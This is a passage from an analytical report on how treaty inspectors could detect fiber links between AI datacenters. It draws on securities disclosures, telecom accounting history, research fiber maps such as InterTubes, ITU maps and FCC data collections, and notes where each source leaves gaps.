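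The second is customer concentration. A company must disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, and how much, but the accounting standard does not require it to name the customer. For Lumen in 2025, the threshold was about $1.24 billion, and all the PCF customers together produced less than a tenth of that. A cloud company could commit several billion dollars to Lumen for a network and stay far below the threshold for years, because the threshold applies to revenue, not contract size.

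In its section on risks, Lumen warns investors that PCF contracts have delivery obligations and performance conditions, that permits, weather or labor shortages could delay construction, and that demand for connections between datacenters could shift. An announced contract therefore doesn't show that a link is working yet. Lumen also reports that some hyperscalers have developed their own infrastructure and now rely less on its network. Links that hyperscalers built themselves would not appear in Lumen's figures.

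Lumen's traffic statistics cannot fill the gap either. Johnson said in November 2026 that AI traffic had grown more than 1,000 percent since April, but that figure covers Lumen's public internet backbone, where AI remains a small share of total traffic. It would not include gradients crossing a customer's private fiber. Johnson took the growth as a sign that businesses were using finished models.

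### When a contract becomes public

US securities rules require a listed company to publish some of its contracts in full, mainly those that fall outside its ordinary business and are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must normally announce such a contract within four business days and later attach it to a report as an exhibit. It can keep ordinary business contracts private unless an exception applies.

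Two of the exceptions could apply to fiber contracts. A company must file a contract on which its business substantially depends, such as a continuing agreement to sell the major part of its services. It must also file a contract to sell property for more than 15 percent of the value of its fixed assets. Lumen's business is selling fiber, so its PCF contracts are probably ordinary business. Lumen's property was worth $19.6 billion at the end of 2025, which would put the 15 percent threshold at about $2.9 billion. The October 2025 deals totaled $1 billion, so they would not have reached the threshold even if the rule treated long-term rights to fiber as a sale of property.

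The SEC reserves exhibit number 10 for material contracts. As these rules would suggest, the eighteen exhibits Lumen lists under that number in its annual report are all management contracts or pay plans. They do not show where Lumen is laying fiber for Microsoft or Anthropic.

Lumen's customers have even less reason to file these contracts, because a billion-dollar contract that is large for Lumen is small for Amazon or Microsoft. The threshold for disclosure rises with the size of the company, so the largest AI developers can sign the largest contracts without having to disclose them, which makes AI harder to monitor. The same contract might well be material for a small listed company such as the datacenter operator WhiteFiber.

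Even if Lumen had to file a PCF contract, it could redact parts of it. Since 2019, companies have been able to redact terms without asking the SEC first, provided the terms are not material and the company normally treats them as confidential. The company must mark each redaction and state on the first page that it has left information out. It may also omit whole schedules if they contain nothing material to investors. Route maps, strand counts and site lists tend to be in the schedules of fiber contracts, so the published document could consist mainly of clauses on payment, liability and repairs.

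What a company may redact depends on what matters to investors. They need to know how much money Lumen will receive and when. Which campus the fiber runs to, and whether it has 24 strands or 240, may not affect the value of the shares, though these details would matter a great deal to an inspector. Before the 2019 change, companies applied for confidential treatment and gave the SEC an unredacted copy. Now the SEC gets one only if its staff ask for it.

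### The capacity swaps of 2001

Lumen also says in its annual report that it records no revenue when it and another carrier exchange transmission capacity at the same time. Recording revenue from such swaps helped to discredit the telecom industry at the end of the dot-com boom, and two companies at the center of the practice, Qwest and Global Crossing, later became part of Lumen. Lumen bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3, which had earlier bought Global Crossing, in 2017.

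Between 1998 and 2001, these companies and several rivals were laying fiber across the United States and under the oceans. Each installed more strands than it needed and recovered some of the cost by selling IRUs in the spare ones. The best customers were other carriers, which could then offer service on routes they had not built. When ordinary demand fell short of forecasts, carriers began to trade capacity with each other so that both sides could report sales.

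Swapping capacity can raise the profits that both carriers report. For example, carrier A sells carrier B capacity for $100 million and buys different capacity from B for the same price on the same day, so almost no net cash changes hands. A records the $100 million sale as revenue at once, but records the purchase as an asset and charges it to expenses over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Leaving aside what the sold capacity cost to build, A appears to have earned $95 million in the first year, and B can show the same result.

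Accounting rules tightened in 1999, making it harder to record all the revenue from a dark fiber sale at once. Global Crossing then pointed investors to its own measure, "cash revenue," which counted money from IRU sales when it came in. This included money that the company was sending back to the same carriers for their capacity. The company went bankrupt in January 2002. In 2005 the SEC found that it had not adequately told investors how much its reported results depended on these reciprocal deals. Three former executives paid $100,000 each to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

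In 2004 the SEC brought a much more serious case against Qwest, charging that it had fraudulently recognized more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, some of it from capacity swaps. According to the SEC, Qwest had backdated contracts and made secret side agreements that let buyers exchange the capacity they had bought for capacity elsewhere. Under accounting rules, a seller that had promised this could not count the sale as final. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty, again without admitting or denying the charges.

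These cases were about the timing and disclosure of revenue. The SEC did not generally claim that the fiber didn't exist, and a contract from the period may well describe actual strands on the route it names. But because of the side agreements, a written contract could name one route while the parties privately understood that the buyer might take another, and its dates could also be wrong. Some buyers wanted the accounting result more than the capacity, so even a genuine sale between two cities was no evidence that anyone intended to send data between them.

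A treaty inspector should compare both parties' contracts and side letters, then check that equipment is attached to the fiber strands. Payments are also useful evidence. The advance payments for PCF are better evidence than the sales Global Crossing announced, as long as the carrier is not returning the money to its customer through a second contract.

In 2001, Qwest wanted to report more business than it had, and auditors and securities regulators have watched for that kind of exaggeration ever since. An AI developer hiding a link would want its records to show less business, so it could barter for the fiber instead of paying cash. Under the accounting Lumen now uses, a simultaneous exchange of capacity produces no revenue. This rule keeps investors from being misled, but it also makes a bartered link harder to find in the accounts.

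### Carriers without public accounts

Only carriers with public investors have to make these disclosures. Lumen's rival Zayo filed annual reports until 2020, when investment firms bought it and took it off the stock exchange. It can still announce deals, but it no longer has to publish audited accounts, a discussion of its risks or a list of material contracts. Private carriers give financial reports to their lenders, usually in confidence.

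The sale of Crown Castle's fiber business had the same effect on a large scale, because it moved the fiber from a listed company's public accounts to Zayo's private ones. An AI developer that wanted to keep a link quiet could buy the fiber from a private carrier, without having to persuade Lumen to hide anything. The private carrier would have no public investors to inform.

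## The InterTubes map of US long-haul fiber

A carrier that discloses nothing to investors may still publish a network map, because customers need to know which cities it reaches. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) combined the maps of Zayo and 19 other providers into one map of long-distance fiber across the lower 48 states. The researchers then used public documents to determine which providers had cables in the same conduits. The work took four years, according to Route Fifty's *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security*. The researchers wanted to find places where one accident could cut off several networks, but an analyst looking for a path between two AI datacenters would use much the same method.

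### Building the map

InterTubes counts a connection as long-haul if it is at least 30 miles long, connects population centers of at least 100,000 people, or is shared by at least two providers. The researchers chose these thresholds by trial and error as they refined the map.

The InterTubes map began with nine providers whose maps contain exact coordinates. These maps came from Internet Atlas, a repository of maps of the physical internet at the University of Wisconsin, and together they yielded 512 conduits between 267 cities. Counting each provider's connection between two cities as a link, EarthLink's map contributed 370 links, while AT&T's, an image file on an outside organization's website, contributed only 57.

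In the second stage, the researchers searched for documents that confirmed these routes and named others using them. They relied especially on records of rights-of-way (permissions to run cables along a road, railroad or pipeline), but also used environmental impact statements, IRU contracts and press releases. For Comcast, useful documents included a rival's franchise agreement with a Virginia county, the utilities pages of a design for a Florida parkway, and photographs from a city council project in Urbana, Illinois. They also accepted weaker evidence, considering a link validated if it followed a known right-of-way or if several providers' maps showed the same path.

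The other 11 providers had published maps without coordinates, often little more than lines between city names. In the third stage, the researchers provisionally placed each line along the nearest known road or railroad. In the fourth, they went back to the documents to confirm or correct each placement. Usually only a few rights-of-way connect two cities, so a document that ruled one out could be enough to identify the path.

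Some of these inferences took several steps. Cox's map showed Gainesville and Ocala, in Florida, as a single dot with two names. A lease in Ocala's city records indicated that Cox used Level 3's fiber between the two cities, and Level 3's map gave the exact route. A news article reported that Comcast used 19,000 miles of Level 3 fiber, with a map that highlighted the same stretch, so the researchers added Comcast to that conduit.

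The finished map has 273 cities, 542 conduits and 2,411 links. Its total length is 113,000 miles, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *113,000 Miles of Cable Power the U.S. Internet* (2016).

### Los Angeles to San Francisco

Sprint's map showed the cities on its network but not the fiber's detailed route between them. To find the path from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers searched for "los angeles to san francisco fiber iru at&t sprint" and found the U.S. Tax Court's *Anschutz Co. v. Comm'r* (2006). The case was about the taxes of the company that owned Qwest in the mid-1990s. Qwest had laid ducts for customers and extra ducts for itself in the same trenches, and the tax authority disputed how Qwest had divided the costs. The judge's opinion therefore describes what Qwest laid, where and for whom.

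In December 1988, Qwest, then a subsidiary of the Southern Pacific railroad, began its first such project, the Coast Route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Its customers included AT&T, Sprint, WilTel and MCI. By 2015, WilTel was part of Level 3, MCI part of Verizon, and Qwest part of CenturyLink. The researchers could use one document to place five of their 20 providers on this route.

The opinion supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Not every customer bought the entire route, and each one's cable ran only through the portions it had bought. The opinion does not list those portions, so a given stretch might contain all five companies' fiber or just two. Qwest finished the project with several unconnected segments of empty duct. It did not join them until March 1995, when it laid another 153 miles, so for several years it had ducts on the Coast Route but no working line through them.

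According to the same opinion, Qwest gave the carrier WorldCom a right in February 1996 to use 24 dark fibers on three other routes: Dallas to Houston, Denver to El Paso, and Santa Clara to Salt Lake City. Qwest installed larger cables than WorldCom needed and kept the remaining strands. The researchers used the opinion as evidence that CenturyLink and Verizon shared these routes, but the InterTubes map omits the strand count. The opinion does not state how many strands Qwest kept or how many cables its spare ducts could hold.

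An inspector should therefore keep the documents behind a map as well as the map, but can't count on finding a document like this for any given route. This one is public because a taxpayer went to court over costs from the 1990s.

### Who shares the conduits

At least two of the 20 providers share 89.67 percent of the 542 conduits, at least three share 63.28 percent, and at least four share 53.50 percent. More than 17 providers share 12 of the conduits. Nineteen of the 20 providers use the conduits from Phoenix to Tucson, Salt Lake City to Denver, and Philadelphia to New York.

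The method may somewhat overstate how much conduit is shared. A short conduit between small towns counts as long-haul only if two providers share it, so the definition excludes some unshared conduits. Placing the routes of the 11 providers with vaguer maps along known rights-of-way could also have inflated sharing. These providers added 1,153 links but only 30 new conduits, and they include the three whose conduits had the most other users on average (XO, NTT and Deutsche Telekom). Durairajan and colleagues suggest that foreign companies expand in the United States by leasing dark fiber or joining other firms' trenches. That is plausible, but wrongly placing a foreign company's route in another firm's conduit would also have made the company appear to share it.

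Even so, the basic finding fits the economics of digging, and it means the map is much better at showing where a link could run than who provides it. If an AI company had one datacenter near Denver and another near Salt Lake City, the map would show a well-known corridor between them and 19 carriers that might have sold the company its fiber.

A single conduit may hold more than 19 providers. InterTubes also examined 4.9 million traceroutes from early 2014. A traceroute is a test that lists the routers a message passes through, and the routers' names often reveal their location and owner. The documents had placed 18 providers in the conduit between Portland and Seattle, and the traceroutes suggested another 13. SoftLayer, a cloud provider whose network was not among the 20 mapped, ranked fifth by number of conduits carrying the traceroute traffic.

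Traceroutes can therefore reveal users missing from documents, but only on networks that carry public traffic. An AI developer's private fiber between its own sites does not carry test messages from outsiders, so the routers at its ends would not appear in such data.

### Missing networks and missing miles

The researchers acknowledge that their map is incomplete. They compare its 20 providers with the more than 40,000 separately run networks that make up the internet, though most of those own no long-distance fiber. The 20 do not include Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook or research networks such as Internet2. The commercial map services that the researchers examined typically covered only five to seven national carriers and did not explain where their information came from.

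For *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018), Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues wanted to know how fast the internet could be if data always took the shortest path through existing fiber, so they asked the map's original researchers for the length of every conduit. In the data they received, the path was unknown for 31 of the 540 conduits, or about 6 percent. These 31 were all long, mostly ran east to west, and made up at least 33 percent of the total distance. Some probably follow shorter conduits already on the map, but there were too many possible combinations to tell which.

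That third of the distance matters for AI because an operator that spreads a training run across distant regions would need long routes like these. The map is more complete for a 100-mile link between neighboring cities than for one across half the country.

The follow-up found gaps in the list of users as well. When Bozkurt and colleagues mapped each provider's network using only the conduits attributed to it, eight of the 20 networks split into disconnected pieces, which would not happen in a working network. AT&T also advertised signal travel times between some cities that were impossible over the conduits attributed to it. Either the map was missing conduits that AT&T used, or it included them without listing AT&T as a user. A provider may therefore have fiber on a route even if the map does not list it there.

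InterTubes also compared the conduit lengths with figures from two research networks and from a company that delivers web content over leased fiber. Many differences were small, but many others were significant, partly because two cities may have several fiber routes between them. In some cases, providers had added spools of extra fiber to a link so that they could sell slower and faster grades of service. Such spools make it harder to check a declared route by timing a signal, because 50 kilometers of spooled fiber delays light as much as a 50-kilometer detour.

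### The last miles to a datacenter

InterTubes maps conduits from city to city, so an analyst needs local maps to trace a route to a particular datacenter. The 2015 researchers used local maps only where necessary. For *Characteristics of Metro Fiber Deployments in the US* (2020), Mani, Hall and colleagues searched the web and collected 204 maps of local networks, mostly from providers' own sites. The maps, which belong to 72 providers, cover about 505,000 miles of conduit in 368 metropolitan areas. The paper calls these miles of fiber, but each conduit contains multiple strands.

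Windstream has the second-widest presence in these local maps, after Zayo, but is missing from InterTubes. Mani and colleagues caution that such rankings may partly reflect which maps they could find. They had no independent record of all installed fiber to check their maps against. They also located 1,184 datacenters, but some providers gave only a facility's city, not its address.

Both kinds of map can omit the cable that serves a large AI campus. Suppose a single provider runs a 20-mile cable from a small city to a rural campus outside any metropolitan area. The cable is too short to qualify as long-haul by length, connects no two large population centers and has only one user, so it meets none of the three conditions in the 2015 paper. It is also outside the area the 2020 study covers. Yet it may be the only part of the link built specifically for AI.

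### One line, many possible capacities

InterTubes shows where conduits run and which providers use them. It has no data on strand counts or lit capacity, and the providers it lists are usually not the final customers. If Meta held an IRU in Zayo's cable, the map would list only Zayo.

The missing strand counts are becoming a bigger problem as cables get larger, because a route map shows a small cable and a large one as the same line. According to the Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025), companies building new routes install several cables at once, often with 864 or 1,728 strands each. At Epoch AI's rate of 51.2 Tbps per pair, one 1,728-strand cable could carry about 44 Pbps, 72 times as much as the 24 fibers that WorldCom obtained in 1996.

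A carrier can add a lot of capacity without changing such a map. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) reports that Lumen added 2.2 million fiber miles along 2,500 route miles in the first part of 2025. That is an average of 880 strands, about the size of one 864-strand cable. Lumen is putting some of its new fiber into spare ducts from the dot-com boom. Those routes may have been on the InterTubes map since 2015, in which case only the strand count is new.

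### Access to the data

The 2015 paper describes its data as openly available, but the researchers deposited the map in PREDICT, a US Department of Homeland Security repository for government and private-sector researchers. According to *Account Requests*, IMPACT, the program that replaced PREDICT, required applicants to belong to an organization that researches cyber risk and to have someone there vouch for them. A coordinator for the applicant's country reviewed foreign applications.

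The repository's future was also uncertain. In October 2018, Sandy Murphy told a network operators' mailing list that IMPACT planned to close that December for lack of funds, which would end access to its data. The program evidently stayed open past December, since it was still posting new datasets in August 2019 (IMPACT, 2019). A treaty body could not safely rely on a national research program for its maps, especially one run by the security department of a country under inspection. The treaty body could repeat the work from the same public sources, though links to old lease agreements and council papers may have stopped working since 2015.

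### Why carriers simplify their maps

Most of the work on InterTubes went into recovering details that the carriers already had. Mani and colleagues say that providers hesitate to share such data because of competition and security. A precise map would help rivals decide where to build and help saboteurs find the cables. Until they ask for a quote, customers choosing a carrier need only the list of cities.

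After the paper appeared, a participant on a network engineers' mailing list complained that the industry treats almost everything as proprietary. Donelan (2015), in *Academic Paper*, replied that an earlier study by ATIS, an industry standards body, had used carriers' confidential maps and had staff who could check details on the ground. The ATIS report had by then disappeared from the web. Carriers will evidently share their maps with a body they trust, and ATIS had far better access than the academics did.

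The InterTubes paper also cites a recommendation in the FCC's National Broadband Plan that the agency collect better information on where ducts and rights-of-way are, as Germany was already doing. With that information, researchers would not have needed to search for documents route by route.

### Maps made since 2015

*Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a paper on internet resilience, lists several research maps that followed InterTubes. iGDB connects physical infrastructure to internet routing data, using inferred rights-of-way. Nautilus and Calypso match internet traffic to undersea cables and cable systems. *A hop away from everywhere* (2023) identifies intercontinental links from traceroutes instead of carriers' maps. These projects add information about traffic, which InterTubes mostly lacks, but they cover only public traffic. *Disjoint in Name Only* warns that researchers have no way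 to combine such evidence without making an "unsupported end-to-end path claim."

*The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) is closer to the problem of AI links because it estimates the fiber paths between cloud companies' datacenter regions. It uses iGDB to find the shortest path through known fiber from city to city. The paper assumes that even a cloud company with its own fiber often shares conduits with others. The method is reasonable for estimating the carbon emissions of a data transfer, but it can't serve as evidence of a link because it produces a path between any two connected cities, whether or not a company uses it.

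Newer maps show datacenters alongside fiber. NLR's *Data Center Infrastructure in the United States, November 2025* (2025), a one-page map from a US national laboratory, shows datacenters, power lines, fiber networks and metropolitan areas. ENR, a construction magazine, describes the fiber routes on an earlier edition as approximate. At that scale, a reader can see that a datacenter is near a fiber route but not whether it is connected to it.

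For other countries, the main resource is the map of land-based networks by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU's 2013 plan for building the map resembles the InterTubes method but relies more on cooperation. The agency asks operators for their data and supplements the answers with annual reports, websites and conference presentations. Staff then draw a "line of best fit" between the known points on a route. On average, 25 to 40 percent of the data was publicly available, but the share ranged from none in some countries to nearly all in others. A trial using only public information covered 19 operators in 13 countries and 186,658 route kilometers.

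The current version of the ITU's map is interactive and marks fiber and microwave links as operational, under construction or planned. An analyst could use these labels to spot a new route before it opens, which is an advantage over InterTubes. The map also includes datacenters, but takes them from Microsoft's cloud and PeeringDB, a database for networks that want to interconnect, so a private AI campus may not appear. The ITU continues to add countries, and its *Network and Digital Infrastructure* reports more than 63,000 km of newly mapped fiber in 16 West African countries. The catalog entry for the fiber layer, ITU (2022), describes the data as a simplified extract that operators and governments are still validating.

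The 2013 plan for the underlying database includes fields for a link's capacity and the number of fibers in its cable, but reserves such details for technical experts who need them. It proposes separate levels of access for the public, ITU members and expert organizations. A treaty body might want a similar arrangement, with fiber counts available to inspectors but not to competitors. However, the ITU asks operators only for what they are willing to provide, leaves out anything they consider confidential, and may withdraw data on request. An operator could therefore hide a link by not reporting it, so maps that carriers must file by law, as in Australia, are potentially stronger evidence.

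## Two collections of carrier data by the US regulator

Two FCC data collections cover details of carriers' networks that public maps leave out. The annual *Fiber Deployment Update*, which began in 1986, gave totals for each carrier, including the percentage of fiber that was lit. In 2014 and 2015 the FCC required thousands of companies to submit far more detailed data, down to individual circuits, and kept most of it confidential.

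### Lit and dark fiber in 1996

Kraushaar, who compiled the update at the FCC, surveyed carriers by telephone and gave them written definitions of each figure. Thirteen carriers reported having long-distance fiber at the end of 1996, totaling 106,807 route miles and 2.95 million fiber miles. Local telephone companies had several times as much fiber, but much of it connected their own exchanges.

The update has two measures of how much of this fiber was working. The percentage lit is the share of fiber miles equipped, at the ends and along the route, to carry at least one telephone call. DS-3 miles estimate the circuits in use. A DS-3 is a channel of about 44 megabits per second (Mbps), and one DS-3 over 100 miles counts as 100 DS-3 miles.

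The published totals are enough for a rough estimate of capacity. AT&T reported 1.259 million fiber miles over 39,057 route miles, with 53.1 percent lit:

strands on an average route = 1,259,000 ÷ 39,057 = 32.2

lit pairs = 32.2 × 0.531 ÷ 2 = 8.6

For its own estimates, the update assumed 1.2 Gbps per pair, the rate of the slowest equipment still in wide use. At that rate, 8.6 pairs carry about 10 Gbps. AT&T's DS-3 figures support this result: its 6.86 million DS-3 miles equal 176 channels on an average route, or nearly 8 Gbps in use.

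With the equipment Epoch AI assumes today, at 51.2 Tbps per pair, the same 8.6 lit pairs would carry about 440 Tbps. That is almost twice the 230 Tbps Epoch AI's giant training run would need at half speed. The two capacity estimates for these pairs differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

Figures for two other carriers confirm that the percentage lit is a poor guide on its own.

| Carrier, end of 1996 | Strands on an average route | Percentage lit | Lit pairs | Lit pairs at 1.2 Gbps each | All pairs at 51.2 Tbps each |
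|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 32.2 | 53.1 | 8.6 | 10.3 Gbps | 830 Tbps |
| Sprint | 20.0 | 80.0 | 8.0 | 9.6 Gbps | 510 Tbps |
| Qwest | 44.1 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 Gbps | 1,130 Tbps |

Sprint had lit a much larger share of its fiber than AT&T but had slightly fewer lit pairs on an average route. Qwest, which had only recently started building its network, had lit barely one pair per route on average. An inspector who looked only at lit capacity would have ranked Qwest last, even though it had the most strands per route and so the most room to grow.

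### What the conversion leaves out

The modern figure of 440 Tbps is better read as an upper limit, because it assumes that fiber from the 1980s and 1990s is in good condition and can carry today's data rates. According to Kraushaar, some carriers had already replaced or supplemented older fiber with a newer type by 1996 to use several wavelengths. Old strands may also have deteriorated, or carriers may have abandoned them.

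The older figure is also uncertain, because some carriers were already installing equipment that sent 10 Gbps over a pair, eight times the rate the update assumed. On a route that used this equipment throughout, 8.6 pairs would have carried 86 Gbps.

Like Lumen's totals, AT&T's average of 32 strands does not describe any particular route. If half of AT&T's route miles had 12 strands and the other half had 52, the average would still be 32. The update does not break down any carrier's network by state or city, so an analyst could not use it to tell whether AT&T had enough fiber between two particular places.

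Year-to-year changes can still be informative. Sprint's fiber mileage grew by only 0.3 percent in 1996, and its lit fiber by about 4 percent, but its DS-3 miles rose by 30 percent. Sprint appears to have added most of this capacity by changing equipment or using it more fully. An inspector who tracked only new route construction, or only lit strands, would have missed most of the increase.

### How reliable the totals were

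Carriers answered voluntarily, and only six of the thirteen gave the percentage of their fiber that was lit in 1996, the figure an inspector would most want. MCI, which had the second-largest network, did not give one. Kraushaar also asked long-distance carriers about their internet traffic, but too few gave adequate answers to fill a table.

Many carriers estimated their total fiber by multiplying their route miles by a typical number of fibers per cable instead of counting strands, and some estimated lit fiber in a similar way. Dividing such a total by the route miles just gives back the carrier's estimate of fibers per cable. Carriers also installed duplicate routes to keep service running after a cable cut, which raised the percentage of fiber that was lit without adding to the traffic they could sell.

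In the edition for 1995, Kraushaar gave AT&T 46,083 route miles. A year later, the figure for the same date was 37,419, 19 percent lower, because AT&T had included test fiber and other unspecified fiber by mistake. The correction cut AT&T's fiber miles by 17 percent but raised the percentage lit from 47.3 to 54.7. These figures imply that lit fiber fell by only about 4 percent, so almost 90 percent of the fiber removed had been dark. A carrier has less reason to count dark strands accurately, since they earn it nothing, but they are the ones it could most easily lease to an AI company.

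The survey was meant to cover only fiber that carriers owned, but the 1996 total in the tables includes 135,494 fiber miles that MCI leased. This keeps the total consistent with earlier years, for which MCI could not separate out its leased fiber. If MCI leased all of those miles from other carriers in the survey, double counting would make the national total almost 5 percent too high.

The update also had gaps because it left out the electric utilities, which strung fiber along their power lines. The FCC only asked long-distance carriers which utility fiber they used. AT&T reported 28,656 fiber miles, Sprint reported none, and several others gave no figure. Fiber that a utility kept for itself or leased to a customer other than a carrier would not appear in the update.

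The fiber series seems to have ended with the edition for 1998, which an archived FCC list of releases dates to September 9, 1999. The reason is unclear. An archived FCC list of infrastructure reports refers readers of a related series, on telephone companies' equipment, to another publication for data after 1999, but doesn't explain why the fiber series ended. The FCC also gave domestic carriers blanket licensing authority in 1999. Both decisions fit a move away from close supervision, but that isn't evidence that one caused the other.

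### A census of dedicated lines

The FCC's second collection was compulsory and gathered data on individual buildings and circuits. It concerned "special access," the regulator's term for dedicated lines between fixed points, rather than connections through the public telephone network or ordinary internet service. The definition in FCC (2014) covers guaranteed service of at least 1.5 Mbps in both directions and explicitly includes lines between two customers' premises, so a private circuit between two datacenters qualifies.

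The FCC wanted the data for price regulation. It capped what the large local telephone companies, such as AT&T and Verizon, could charge for some of these lines, and had relaxed the caps where it expected competition. In August 2012 it suspended further relaxations because its tests for competition were not working. That December, it ordered a one-time collection to find out where competitors had built networks and how this affected prices.

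Competing providers (those other than the established local telephone company) had to answer the most detailed questions about facilities. For each building or cell tower they had connected, they reported the address, whether the connection used fiber, and the total bandwidth they sold there. If they held the connection under an IRU, they named the company that owned most of the strands. They also reported bandwidth they supplied to themselves or an affiliate.

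Each competing provider also had to submit a digital map of the fiber routes it owned or held under IRUs. The map had to show where the provider's network joined other companies' networks and the year each point began operating. Finally, the provider listed its charges for every circuit in every month of 2013, with a customer identifier, a circuit number, the bandwidth and the location where the circuit ended.

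If a cloud company had bought a 100 Gbps circuit between two of its datacenters from such a provider, the FCC would have received both addresses, the customer's identity, the bandwidth, the months of service and a map of the fiber that the circuit could have used. No licensing file, securities filing or public map combines all of these. Only the exact path would remain uncertain, because the provider mapped its whole network rather than each circuit.

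Dark fiber would have left less evidence in the data. Under the FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Special Access Data Collection* (2014), owners had to report buildings connected by unlit fiber but could enter zero for bandwidth. They did not have to submit bills for it or report revenue from selling it. So two datacenters exchanging hundreds of terabits per second over leased dark fiber could have appeared as two addresses with no bandwidth. The questions about locations and maps also did not require the number of strands, which would at least have allowed an estimate of potential capacity.

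If the owner had granted an IRU, it was supposed to leave those connections out unless it still had other strands to the building. The IRU holder would report them instead. This prevented the double counting found in the older survey, but it worked only if the holder was also required to respond.

### Who had to respond

The FCC refused to exempt small providers because it had found that competition could vary from building to building, so even a tiny company might matter to customers in a particular office park. A provider with a single cable between two datacenters could therefore be subject to the rules.

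Buyers of dedicated lines had much lighter duties. They had to answer only if they were subject to the FCC's jurisdiction and had spent at least $5 million on such lines in 2013 in the areas covered. The FCC's *Report and Order* (2013) also excluded several categories of buyer, including those that were under FCC jurisdiction only because they provided an "information service," such as internet access. Many cloud companies probably qualified for this exclusion. In that case, the FCC would have learned about their circuits from the sellers but could not have checked the sellers' answers against the buyers'.

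The original design included such checks. It asked buyers and sellers about the same transactions so that analysts could find and investigate differences. In August 2014, however, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal paperwork requirements, approved the collection on condition that the FCC make many of the questions for buyers optional.

The geographic limits matter more for AI links. The FCC collected data only where the established telephone company was subject to its price caps. These areas included most of the country's telephone lines but left out the territories of 754 mostly small, rural companies. Providers did not have to map their fiber there, so a route across several states could appear on a provider's map with gaps, and a datacenter on cheap rural land might not appear at all.

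The established telephone companies did not have to file fiber maps for their own territories either, because the FCC assumed they already had some kind of connection to every building there. This was reasonable for a study of competition, where the question was whether anyone else could serve the building. But an inspector using the data would be missing the routes of some of the largest fiber owners.

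### Companies that supply themselves

Unlike the federal licensing rules for carriers, the special access collection had no general exemption for private networks. A coalition of small buyers asked the FCC to exempt facilities a company supplied to itself and providers that served only their affiliates. The FCC refused to go beyond the reductions the budget office had already required.

The FCC staff's published answers confirm this. The staff said that serving its own facilities over a private fiber network does not exempt a company, which "may still be required to file." To be required to file, a company had to be subject to the FCC's jurisdiction and fall into one of the categories of respondent, and the staff did not say that every owner of private fiber met both conditions. A carrier that used some of its fiber for its own datacenters clearly met them, but it is less certain whether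 a company with no telecom business did.

The regulator gave cities and public utilities more specific instructions. They had to report every building connected to their fiber, even if the strands were dark, but could omit routes they did not expect to use for additional buildings within five years. Under a similar rule for AI companies, a finished private link between two campuses might never appear on a map, because its owner would have no plans to connect anyone else.

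The FCC's *Comprehensive Market Data Collection for Interstate Special Access Services* (2013), which the agency submitted to the budget office, gives the legal argument for collecting data from companies other than common carriers. One section of the Communications Act lets the FCC demand information from common carriers about their business. For other companies, the FCC relied on the Act's first section, which it read as covering anyone in the market that provides interstate communication by wire or radio. If that reading is right, the FCC can ask a company about private fiber even when it could not require the company to license that fiber. However, the FCC made this argument for a market study, and a developer that sold nothing could reply that it was not part of a market.

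### The cable companies' objections

Cable television companies objected most strongly to the maps. They told the FCC that they did not keep such detailed maps and would have to send people out to inspect their networks. One company estimated that mapping one large city would cost $4 million, and mapping all its franchise areas at least $50 million.

Their trade associations proposed that each company submit whatever maps it already had. A company could instead file a list of its facilities and customers or an "airline" map, which joins points with straight lines. USTelecom, which represents telephone companies, opposed this as too vague to show where competition was possible.

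The FCC rejected the proposal because staff would have had to convert inconsistent maps into a common format and fill in the missing routes themselves. Similar work for InterTubes took four years. The FCC instead set a standard scale of 1:24,000, detailed enough to identify the street but not the cable's position within it. It expected companies to know, without a survey, which streets their fiber followed, and noted that one of them, Cox, had acknowledged having maps of both its main routes and its branches to customers.

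Cox had a stronger complaint about the points where it connected to other networks. It said staff might have to walk the routes looking for splices to identify every point and the year it began operating. The FCC responded by accepting entries from an existing industry database, as long as the company certified that they were current. It also stopped requiring starting dates before 1995 if a company did not know them.

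The cable companies eventually won a larger concession when the budget office's conditions excused them from mapping the fiber between their main network and individual customers. The FCC could still see their longer routes and a separate list of connected buildings, but not the fiber that linked those buildings to the routes. The data would therefore omit the last few miles to a datacenter, which are also missing from the InterTubes map.

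These disputes suggest that long-distance links would be cheaper to report than the links in the FCC's study. An association of rural telephone companies said its members generally had maps of their longer routes but not of the lines to customers. An AI agreement would need maps of customer lines only for large datacenters, not for every office building and cell tower.

### Four years from order to decision

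The collection was slow even though it was mandatory. The FCC ordered it in December 2012 and issued detailed instructions in September 2013. In August 2014, the budget office approved a reduced version that asked only about 2013 instead of 2010 and 2012.

Companies to which the questions did not apply had to certify this by December 15, 2014. Of the others, those with more than 1,500 employees had to submit their data by January 29, 2015, and the rest by February 27. The last billing records therefore arrived more than a year after the period they described, although companies had to make their maps accurate as of the filing date. That delay was acceptable for a study of prices, but an AI company could now build or light a link in much less time.

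The FCC estimated that 4,000 companies would need an average of 134 hours each, or 536,000 hours in total. At 2,000 working hours a year, that equals a year's work for 268 people. The FCC put the additional annual cost at $10 million. The budget office's changes had already reduced the expected hours by more than 40 percent before these estimates.

Companies complained that much of the work would be manual. Alaska Communications Systems and Cincinnati Bell told the FCC that they would have to search paper archives or create records that did not exist. AT&T warned that it would need to check the results of complicated database searches by hand and that the amount of data might overwhelm the FCC. The agency accepted that the burden was large but said it could not design one form to suit every company's billing system.

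The penalty for failing to respond was up to $160,000 for each violation or each day that it continued, with a maximum of $1,575,000 for a single continuing violation. A company fined at the full daily rate would reach the maximum in ten days. That would be a weak deterrent for an AI developer spending billions of dollars on datacenters. Giving false answers was riskier because it could lead to imprisonment under federal law.

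In April 2017 the FCC used the data to remove many of the remaining price controls. Its main test treated a county as competitive if at least half of the locations with demand for dedicated lines were within half a mile of a location served by a competing provider. The test depended on where competitors had connections, not on the capacity of those connections, so the FCC had little need to know how much data any two buildings could exchange.

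### The secure enclave

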